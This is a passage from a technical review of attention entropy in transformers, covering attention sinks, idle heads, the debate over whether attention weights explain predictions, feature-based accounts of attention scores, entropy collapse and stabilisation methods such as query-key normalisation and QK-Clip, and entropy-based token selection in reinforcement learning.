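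Experiments on language modelling, a much broader task, support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues gave each head a gate, a learned factor that scales the head's output depending on the current hidden state, so the head could reduce its output without a sink. The share of sink heads fell from 46% to 6%, and the model predicted text equally well, with a perplexity of 10.1 in both cases. With gates that did not depend on the input, the share was 41%. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with input-dependent gates had no attention sink even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

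Barbero and colleagues emphasise a different benefit of sinks, which is limiting how much tokens mix. Every attention layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. In one test, they changed one word in a prompt for Google's Gemma 7B, for instance from "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to the vectors of other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the special token that marks the beginning of the text, which is the usual sink. This is compatible with the idea of a sink as an off switch, since a head that adds nothing to a token's vector can't mix in information from other tokens.

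The two groups disagree about the effect of long texts. Barbero and colleagues expected training on longer texts to produce more sinks, because longer texts create more mixing. In models with about 120 million parameters, they found almost no sinks after training on 128-token texts and many after training on longer ones. Sun and colleagues saw little difference between maximum lengths of 256 and 4,096 tokens in their larger models. When they trained only on predictions beyond the first 1,024 positions, the share of sink heads fell to 13%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads to ignore distant text when nearby text is enough. The experiments differ in model size, amount of training and design, so they do not settle which explanation is better.

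Removing the sink from a trained model does far more harm than training a model without one. In a test by Barbero and colleagues, leaving out the beginning-of-text token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in models that had always seen it during training. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes the sink token, which can be important for the whole model, from the heads that attend to it, many of which may be expendable.

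### Telling idle heads from active ones

Some sinks do carry information. Fesser and colleagues studied vision transformers, in which a sink can be an image patch or a special token. In the largest version of Meta's DINOv2, they found two groups of sinks with the same attention pattern. In the early and middle layers, most had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. In deeper layers, many had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting.

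Setting the value vectors of the near-zero sinks to zero made little difference, but giving those sinks an ordinary value vector disrupted the model's final representation of the image. The model was sensitive to removing the broadcasting sinks' contribution. Gates eliminated the near-zero sinks in these models but led to more broadcasting ones. A row of attention weights, and therefore its entropy, can look the same for both kinds of sink.

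In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding idle heads in 14 language models. One used low average entropy, while others used the weight on the first token, the length of the value vectors or the length of the head's output. For each score, they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original.

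The average length of a head's output, relative to the other heads in its layer, was the best score for identifying inactive heads in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. Relying on the attention weight on the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average. One reason is that a head can be inactive without a single attention sink if it spreads its attention over several tokens with short value vectors. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose not to treat high entropy as a sign of inactivity because heads with broad attention are common in the early layers, which tend to be important.

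### Entropy that changes with the input

Whether a head is idle can also depend on the text. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that puts nearly all its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in this head and the beginning-of-text token has the shortest, so the head switches between contributing strongly and contributing almost nothing, while its entropy stays low. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama-2-7B that has varied attention patterns on code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text, so its entropy would change too.

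In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used such differences to process long texts faster. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found that some heads, which they call rigid, had an entropy below $10^{-5}$ throughout the text, while the entropy of others, which they call dynamic, rose and fell with the query. A head could be rigid on one text and dynamic on another, so they classify the heads again for each input. Rigid heads get a small fixed amount of computation, and dynamic heads get more where their entropy changes sharply.

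The threshold is strict. For ordinary attention weights, an entropy below $10^{-5}$ means that less than a millionth of the weight lies outside the top token. But Xu and colleagues don't use the ordinary weights, which would take too long to compute. They split the text into segments and combine the largest and smallest values of the queries and keys in each one. Their formula, as printed, also omits the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$, and this omission makes the softmax sharper. A head that is rigid by this measure may therefore have a higher token-by-token entropy. The study also doesn't test whether rigid heads are idle, and a head that always copies the previous token would be rigid too.

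Entropy depends on the text, so two conditions are best compared using almost identical texts. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with Dutch stories from psychology experiments on coherence illusions, in which readers fail to notice that a text makes no sense. In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The earlier mention of an apple makes it easy to miss that "again" is wrong. The comparison story changes a single word, so that the fruit she does not eat is a green pear. This story is also incoherent, but it doesn't mention an apple before she "again" eats one.

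The experiment had 36 sets of such stories, each of which also included two coherent versions. The language models showed the illusion too. For GEITje, a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters, the surprisal of "an apple" (the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability) averaged 8.5 bits when the matching word had appeared earlier and 17.4 bits when it had not.

Takmaz and colleagues then calculated the entropy of each head's attention from the trigger word, "again", to the preceding text, and subtracted one condition's entropy from the other's. They left out the trigger's weight on itself and rescaled the remaining weights. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2 model, most of the heads whose entropy differed were in the later half of the layers. In the illusion condition, some of these heads had higher entropy, meaning broader attention, and others had lower entropy. The differences were spread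 over more layers in a larger GPT-2 model, and were strongest in the middle layers of EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters.

Matching the stories largely rules out text length as an explanation, but attention sinks could still explain the difference. The calculation includes the first token, so a head's entropy could change because attention moved to or from a sink, not because it shifted between the apple and the pear. With hundreds of heads, some would also differ by chance, so it matters whether the same pattern appears in new stories.

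A second experiment with "again" used 288 stories about two people, and Takmaz and colleagues describe its map of entropy differences in the medium GPT-2 model as similar to the original. The differences were smaller in an experiment with "too". They also ablated the 25 heads that had differed most in the original experiment. In that experiment, the ablation changed the surprisal in every condition except the one in which the apple had not been mentioned before. The result was much the same in the second "again" experiment, but in the "too" experiment all conditions changed. Takmaz and colleagues conclude that the heads share a mechanism for tracking coherence, which may work differently for different trigger words.

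## Does a head's attention show what drove the output?

People often explain a model's output by colouring the input words by attention weight and treating the darkest ones as the reason. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice and started a debate that continues today.

Jain and Wallace's models were recurrent classifiers, not transformers. A BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, produces one hidden state per word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the model classifies the text from the weighted sum. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

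For the first test, they used two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out removes the word and measures how much the output probabilities change. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the mean correlations for four tasks, with a range where the two classes differ.

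| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of film review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (sentiment of whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (diagnosis from hospital notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

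The averaging model in the last column processes each word separately before taking the weighted sum, and its attention agrees much better with the gradients. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the BiLSTM's weaker agreement comes from its hidden states. The state at "waste" can contain information from the whole review, so a high weight on that state is not necessarily a high weight on the word itself.

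Kendall's τ also counts the order of irrelevant words, which adds noise. But this noise should have lowered the averaging model's correlations too, and the two importance measures generally correlated better with each other than with attention.

For the second test, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and left the hidden states unchanged. In one negative film review, the median change in the output was only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction within 0.01. In the same review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 (clearly negative) with both. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Shuffling often changed those predictions a lot, probably because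 a few words indicate the diagnosis.

### Entropy ignores which token has the weight

Shuffling a row of attention weights doesn't change its entropy, because the order of the terms doesn't affect their sum. If a head puts 0.7 of its weight on "waste" and 0.1 each on "what", "a" and "was", the entropy stays at 0.94 nats if you swap the weights on "waste" and "was". Normalised, top-k and Rényi entropy also stay the same. Only fixed-position entropy can change, if the shuffle moves weight across its cut-off.

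The debate is about whether a high weight on "waste" explains the prediction, but entropy is the same whichever word has that weight. Even if attention weights explained predictions perfectly, their entropy would not. In the diabetes result, shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions but left the entropy of every row unchanged.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the attention weights matter. Jain and Wallace found only a weak trend for alternative weights to be harder to find when the original attention was concentrated on one word. For many texts with a very high top weight, a quite different weighting still gave the same prediction.

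### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, without showing that any one trained model would produce the new weights. The average IMDb review has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

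They first checked whether the tasks required attention at all by training models with the attention weights fixed to be uniform. They compared these models with ones that learned the weights, using F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. With uniform weights, the score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on a second news task. They excluded both tasks from the remaining experiments. The most striking of the correlations, the 0.1 on 20 Newsgroups, is weaker evidence as a result, since attention contributed little there. The result also calls for caution about entropy, because uniform weights have the highest possible entropy, yet the models that used them were almost as accurate as those with learned attention.

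Next they retrained the original model with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. The weights were fairly stable on SST, but on the diabetes task they varied a lot for patients without the diagnosis. This makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for these patients.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete alternative models, which they called adversaries. Training rewarded an adversary for keeping its predictions $\hat y_a$ close to the original model's predictions $\hat y_b$ and for moving its attention weights $\alpha_a$ away from the original's weights $\alpha_b$:

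$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the distance between the two sets of output probabilities, KL measures how much the attention weights diverge, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. On IMDb, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.906 and the original had 0.902, although their attention weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 (the maximum is 0.69). So trained models can make similar predictions with different attention. But for a given change in the predictions, their attention differed less from the original's than the weights Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text.

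In the last experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights contain useful information by fixing them in a simple network that processes each word without its context. On IMDb, the network scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights and 0.700 with an adversary's. The BiLSTM's weights therefore identify words that are informative on their own. The adversary's weights did badly on three of the four tasks but worked as well as the BiLSTM's on the fourth, distinguishing two types of anaemia.

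However, that IMDb adversary classified reviews as well as the original model (F1 score of 0.905) while attending to words that were poor guides for the simple network, presumably because its hidden states contained information from other words. The experiment shows that ordinary attention picks out useful words, but not that the BiLSTM's prediction depended on those words in particular.

The two sides also mean different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace want a faithful explanation, one that identifies the words responsible for the prediction. They argue that if very different weights give the same prediction, one cannot conclude that the model made it because of where it attended. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers only ask for a plausible explanation, a reconstruction that makes sense to people. A prediction can have several plausible explanations, and judging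 them requires human evaluation, which neither study included. The two papers are closer on faithfulness than their titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the adversaries should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. A claim about mechanism needs an explanation that is faithful as well as plausible.

### What carries over to transformers

A transformer has no single row of attention weights that could serve as the explanation. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) counts the ways to turn its attention into one score per token. One can average the heads, multiply them or pick one, do the same with the layers, and extract the scores from the resulting matrix in one of four ways. With $H$ heads per layer and $M$ layers, this gives $(2+H)(2+M) \times 4$ possible explanations of one prediction, or 784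 for the base version of BERT.

Transformers also mix information across positions, as Jain and Wallace suspected the BiLSTM did. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the hidden states in BERT. A token's median contribution to the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed the most in 30% of cases. A late-layer head that attends to the position of "Rome" therefore draws on a vector with information from much of the text.

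Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map that recovered 93% of the input tokens from the last layer's hidden states. But knowing which token a vector started from does not show which part of the vector a head uses.

Transformers also have many routes from input to output. The residual stream carries information past any head that does not use it, and other heads may take over a head's function. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to manipulate many heads at once to change a model's prediction. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer compensates by attending to it. They did not examine this in detail, but when they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to manipulate fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

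*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) uses a version of Jain and Wallace's second test suited to text-generating models. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, in every head and layer. With a constant of 2, attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and seemed to get worse in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In OPT-1.3B, the effects were mixed and roughly cancelled out.

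They conclude that average attention describes a model's behaviour but does not drive it. The evidence for this is limited. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, not at the distances of 40 to 90 tokens where they report no benefit. They also used only two random seeds for each Llama model. The rise is surprisingly small, given that adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. Pushing all heads in the same direction could also hide effects that individual heads would have.

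Attention weights can indicate what influenced the output if researchers treat the heads separately. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) estimated how much each earlier token influences a generated text. Averaging the weights over all heads is unreliable for this, so they learned how much to rely on each head from the measured effects of removing tokens. Their estimates were about as good as those of methods that remove many tokens for every new text. The weights alone were not enough, because the method needed causal experiments to establish which heads to rely on.

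### Different weights, same head output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that in long texts, a head's output does not determine its attention weights. For example, if the value vectors have only one dimension and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, the head outputs 1 whether the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 or a third each. The entropy is 0.64 nats in the first case and 1.10, the maximum, in the second, but the rest of the model receives the same vector from this head.

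A head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j a_j v_j$. If there are more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, the vectors are linearly dependent, so some numbers $b_j$, not all zero, satisfy $\sum_j b_j v_j = 0$. Adding $b_j$ to each weight $a_j$ leaves the output unchanged.

The new weights must also sum to 1, so the $b_j$ must sum to 0. This extra condition can be met whenever the number of tokens exceeds the dimension by at least two. The weights also can't become negative, but softmax weights are always above zero, so it is enough to keep the $b_j$ small. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so for a text of 128 tokens, the weights could change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output.

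In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out a gap in this proof. It shows that other valid weights would give the same output, but not that the head could produce them. The head computes its scores from queries and keys, and if these have 64 dimensions, the matrix of scores for a whole text has a rank of at most 64. Many alternative weightings may violate this limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the proof suggests, especially if the keys are small, but still not reliably unique. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, they ask whether the model could have produced the alternative weights.

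For a given model and text, the queries and keys determine each row of attention weights, so its entropy has a single value. The proof shows that part of the attention pattern may still have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues remove this part mathematically and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak of attention on the separator token, which fits the evidence that such attention sinks often add little to a head's output.

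Effective attention can include negative weights, so researchers can't calculate its Shannon entropy. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution, so their entropy can be calculated.

### Why a head attends to a particular token

Since 2025, several groups have tried to explain the attention pattern itself. Kamath and colleagues explain it in terms of features, which are directions in the residual stream that each correspond to a recognisable kind of content, such as the name of an aunt or uncle. They find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

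A head's score for a pair of tokens, before the softmax, is a product of the vectors at the two positions. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q^\top W x_k \approx \sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g\, (u_f^\top W u_g)$$

$x_q$ is the vector at the position that attends, and $x_k$ is the vector at the position it attends to. $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $u_f$ and $u_g$ are feature directions, and $a_f$ and $b_g$ are their strengths at the two positions. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. A constant and an error term account for what the features don't capture.

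Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Asked to answer yes or no, the model says "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the color is changed to red. Some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the color to "banana" if the two match, while others, the discordance heads, do so if they don't. The yellow and banana features together raise the score in the concordance heads and lower it in the discordance heads, and the red and banana features do the opposite. The researchers had expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

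To test this, the researchers weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one in the input to these heads, but left the word "yellow" in the prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also appeared to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

Entropy could miss all of this. Suppose that when the banana is yellow, a concordance head puts 0.8 of its attention on "banana" and a discordance head puts 0.8 on an attention sink, with each head splitting the rest equally between two other tokens. When the banana is red, the two heads swap patterns. Each head's entropy is 0.64 nats in both prompts, even though the answer is the opposite. Even if the entropy did change in practice, it would not show that the heads compare an object with its color.

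Sometimes even the full row of weights is misleading. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that put 0.87 of its weight on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" when it processed "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". The two words have no obvious connection. The largest contribution to the attention score came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit.

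Luger and colleagues suspected that the head detects places that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. In 185 test sentences that listed four cities from a country and one from elsewhere, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city 98% of the time. They caution that this explains only part of what the head does.

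The same attention pattern can also have more than one cause. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied prompts that list which object is in each box and then ask where one object is, such as the jam. A head can find the right box by its place in the list or by the word "jam". To separate these causes, they compared how queries relate to keys that match in one respect with how they relate to keys that don't, and kept the directions in which those relationships differ.

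In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, swapping either the order information or the word information between two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. The heads therefore used both kinds of information. An attention row focused on the correct box would have the same entropy whichever kind the head used.

These methods leave a good deal unexplained. Lee and colleagues must choose in advance which features to look for, and their method doesn't account for all of the score. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the features that determine where a head attends are not always the ones that matter for its output, so a complete account has to cover both.

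Some of the explanations are also disputed. Kamath and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, certain heads attend to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature there. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* challenges this kind of account for Llama 3 models, using prompts that put the options before or after the question. If the options come first, causal masking stops the question from influencing the vectors at the options, so the model can't yet have marked one of them as correct. However, the post considers only heads that affect the answer directly, and acknowledges that a "correct answer" mechanism could work through indirect effects.

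Feature-level methods also can't fully explain entropy yet. They break down the score for one pair of tokens at a time, but the softmax divides a fixed total weight among all visible tokens. A token can receive 90% of the weight because its own score is high or because all the others are low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at other positions by hand, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter for how the weight is divided.

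## What happens when attention entropy collapses during training?

During training, a transformer's attention can become so concentrated that its entropy falls almost to zero. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) called this "entropy collapse" in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* and found that it tends to occur when the loss oscillates or diverges. They tracked entropy, averaged over positions, heads and examples, in models for images, translation, speech and text. In a well-tuned vision transformer, sharp dips in entropy coincided with an early fluctuation in the loss. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to near zero and training diverged.

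Entropy collapse is a sudden drop in attention entropy to a very low level. A gradual fall is not a problem, and entropy declined steadily in some of the paper's most stable runs.

### From large weights to an unstable loss

The proposed explanation starts with the query and key matrices. Attention scores are dot products of queries and keys, so they can grow if training makes either longer. *QUEST* (2026) describes how queries and keys can reinforce each other's growth. A longer query sharpens one token's attention, a longer key attracts attention from many tokens, and long keys can cause the related queries to grow further.

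Large scores make the softmax sharper and more sensitive to updates. For example, if two tokens have scores of 1.0 and 1.1, their weights are 0.475 and 0.525. An update that raises the first score by 0.2 swaps the weights, moving 0.05 of the attention. If all the scores are multiplied by ten, before and after the update, the weights start at 0.27 and 0.73. The update then raises the first score by 2 and moves 0.46 of the attention. Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2026) prove in *Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon* that if the largest and smallest changes in a row of scores differ by $r$, at most $\tanh(r/4)$ of the weight can move, a limit that both examples reach.

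When small updates have large effects, the loss can become sharply curved. Gradient descent follows the slope at the current point, so if the slope changes quickly, a step can overshoot the minimum and land at a higher loss on the other side. Researchers measure the steepest curvature, or sharpness, as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. For AdamW, a common optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates), Zhai and colleagues use a stability threshold of $38/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and expect training to diverge above it.

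### The lowest possible entropy

Zhai and colleagues also proved how low attention entropy can go for scores of a given size. For a row of attention over $N$ tokens,

$$H \ge \ln\bigl(1+(N-1)\beta\bigr) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{N(N-1)}\,\beta}{1+(N-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = \exp\left(-\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{N-1}}\right)$$

$H$ is the row's entropy in nats. The combined score norm $\sigma$ is the product of two spectral norms, $\|W_K W_Q^\top\|_2$ and $\|XX^\top\|_2$. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the key and query matrices, and the rows of $X$ are the tokens' input vectors. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length.

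The entropy is lowest when one token has a high score and all the others share the same lower score. In that case, $\beta$ is the weight of an ordinary token divided by the weight of the top token. For 128 tokens, where the maximum entropy is 4.85 nats, the formula gives these values:

| Combined score norm $\sigma$ | Largest weight in the worst case | Lowest possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
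| 1 | 2.1% | 4.84 |
| 5 | 54% | 2.90 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.06 |

With a norm of 1, attention has to be almost uniform. With a norm of 10, it can be almost entirely on one token, so moderate growth in the weights is enough to make collapse possible. But a large norm doesn't guarantee collapse, since large scores that are all equal still give uniform attention. The theorem leaves out the usual division of scores by $\sqrt{d}$, so in a head with 64-dimensional queries and keys, the norm would have to be eight times as large for the same result.

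### Cutting the temperature

To test whether entropy collapse leads to instability, Zhai and colleagues induced it while training a vision transformer to classify images. They divided all attention scores by a temperature, normally 1, and suddenly reduced the temperature to 0.1, which made every score ten times as large.

At epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the learning rate was still rising from its low initial value. When they made the cut then, entropy in the first layer dropped to near zero, sharpness exceeded the stability threshold and training became unstable. The same cut at epoch 50 lowered entropy less, and sharpness stayed below the threshold. The model recovered but ended up less accurate than one trained without the cut.

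Cutting the temperature below 0.15 at epoch 10 caused instability, but the model recovered from smaller cuts. Zhai and colleagues also raised the temperature to 100, which made attention more diffuse. Accuracy fell but the model recovered, so the instability was not just a reaction to any sudden change.

The experiment provides causal evidence that enlarging the scores early in training can destabilise it. It can't isolate the effect of entropy, because the cut lowers entropy by enlarging the scores, which also changes the gradients that reach the queries and keys. Low entropy may therefore only be a marker of large scores, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether entropy collapse causes instability. Low entropy alone may not be enough to cause it, since attention sinks give most heads in the larger Llama 3.1 models low entropy and those models still trained successfully.

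### Reparametrised weights

If growing weights are the problem, limiting their spectral norm should help. Zhai and colleagues replaced each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\|W\|_2}\,W$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. Dividing by the spectral norm sets it to 1, and multiplying by $\gamma$ lets training raise or lower it through a single parameter. The model can still represent the same functions, but the norm changes more smoothly.

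They compared this method with a standard vision transformer in eight settings, combining two learning rates, two batch sizes, and training with or without a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start. The standard model diverged in seven of the eight. With reparametrised weights, all eight runs converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4% on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. A version without the learned $\gamma$ was also stable but reached only 69.8%, so keeping the norm small is not enough to make the model accurate.

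The remedy was less reliable in very deep translation models. With 50 layers each in the encoder and decoder, it kept all three runs of a standard design from diverging, but with 100 layers all three still diverged. In a design with rescaled residual connections, two of three 100-layer runs diverged without the remedy, and none diverged with it.

These results support controlling the weights, but they don't show that higher entropy was responsible, because Zhai and colleagues reparametrised every linear layer, not just the queries and keys, and removed the usual normalisation layers from the vision transformer. In self-supervised image training, they also found a separate instability caused by large gradients in the early layers. Preventing those gradients did not prevent entropy collapse.

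### How newer models limit attention scores

Many recent models limit the scores more directly through query-key normalisation, which rescales each query and key to a standard length before taking their dot product. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) calls this a simple and effective remedy that also allows higher learning rates. If the vectors have 128 dimensions and a root-mean-square value of 1, each has a length of $\sqrt{128}$, so scores can't exceed about 11.3 after the usual division by $\sqrt{128}$. Learned scale factors can raise this limit.

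How queries and keys are normalised affects whether attention scores keep growing. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes training with the method from the language model OLMo-3, which normalises the queries and keys of all heads in a layer together. This limits only the combined size of the heads, so a few could dominate and scores kept growing. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth. The problem also appeared in a baseline trained with Muon, an optimiser that has become popular for large models.

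*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) found that attention scores exploded more often with Muon than with AdamW. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the largest score soon exceeded 1,000. For the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, the team introduced QK-Clip, which checks each head's largest score after an update and shrinks that head's query and key weights if the score exceeds 100. For example, if the largest score is 400, QK-Clip halves both weight matrices in an ordinary attention head, which reduces the scores to a quarter of their size.

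K2's largest attention scores stayed at the cap for about the first 30% of training, then fell below it. The loss never spiked during training on 15.5 trillion tokens. There was no K2 run without clipping, so this doesn't show how unstable the full model would have been without it.

Kimi Team did not use query-key normalisation because K2 stores keys in compressed form when generating text and never computes them in full. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) adapts normalisation to this design. In a smaller model, the adapted normalisation kept the largest attention scores lower than QK-Clip did and produced fewer large gradient spikes.

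However, these methods don't guarantee high entropy. If one score is 10 above all the others, the entropy of a 128-token row falls to about 0.06 nats, and K2's threshold allows much larger differences. *DriveZero* (2026), a study of self-driving, uses a threshold of 1,000 and still reports a smoother loss with clipping. This also suggests that training can be stable without a strict limit on how concentrated attention becomes.

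*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest causal evidence for the role of the query and key weights. They studied GPT-2-sized models whose training collapsed because of rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic. The query matrix's spectral norm (its largest singular value) grew out of control even when they introduced the errors outside the query and key calculations.

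At each training step, researchers removed the part of the update along the three strongest directions of the query and key matrices, then rescaled the rest to the update's original size. This kept the query matrix's norm between 11 and 15, and none of the four runs collapsed. When they removed an equal amount from other directions, the norm reached 237 to 491 and two of the four runs collapsed. Growth in particular directions of the query and key weights therefore helped cause the collapse. However, runs with query-key normalisation remained healthy at norms of up to 46.5, although unprotected runs collapsed at much lower values.

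Xie and colleagues also compared remedies, applying each when the same warning signal appeared. Clipping the queries and keys rescued both runs they tried it on, but cutting the learning rate tenfold did not prevent divergence. Changing only how the softmax handled its maximum score didn't restore healthy training either.

### Is entropy still what researchers monitor?

Researchers still monitor attention entropy, but several recent studies rely on the size of the attention scores instead. Kimi Team track the largest score in each head. Xie and colleagues take the largest score at each position, average these over a small set of texts and use the highest layer average. When that average exceeds 30, their system turns on query-key normalisation. In one run, the warning came at least 1,500 steps before the unprotected model collapsed, while the loss was still normal. The warning also appeared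 in a run without the rounding fault, so it is not specific to failure.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, list attention entropy and the largest attention score among the quantities that developers track in frontier training. Both can take a lot of extra work or computation to obtain because modern models use FlashAttention, a fast method that never stores the full matrix of attention scores. Getting the largest score requires changing the FlashAttention code or repeating part of the computation.

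Huang and colleagues instead monitor how the product of the query and key matrices changes between checkpoints. Changes concentrated in a few directions can indicate accumulating errors. In one run with deliberately introduced rounding faults, the pattern of changes became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. This method uses only the weights, so it doesn't measure how concentrated attention is on any particular text.

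Entropy remains useful in reinforcement learning, where *TQL* (2026) tracks it in transformers that estimate future rewards. Query-key normalisation and Zhai and colleagues' reparametrisation both raised entropy and improved performance, though less than the study's own method.

### Sorting tokens in reinforcement learning

Attention entropy can also help decide which tokens a model should learn from. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with reinforcement learning. Such training usually applies one reward to every token of an answer, even though some tokens may provide more useful updates than others.

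Anchors are the 20% of tokens in each answer with the lowest normalised attention entropy at layer 20, and explorers are the 20% with the highest. Models trained on only anchors or only explorers were compared with models trained on all tokens or a random 20%. The table shows accuracy in percent on AIME, a difficult maths competition, and the average over AIME and three other maths tests.

| Tokens used in training | AIME | Average of four tests |
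|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | 5.83 | 34.39 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 | 33.70 |
| Anchors only | 5.60 | 31.72 |
| Explorers only, all 8 runs | 4.62 | 22.10 |
| Explorers only, 3 runs that did not collapse | 12.31 | 35.80 |
| All, emphasis moving from low to high entropy | 9.75 | 37.15 |
| All, emphasis moving from high to low entropy | 3.78 | 36.85 |

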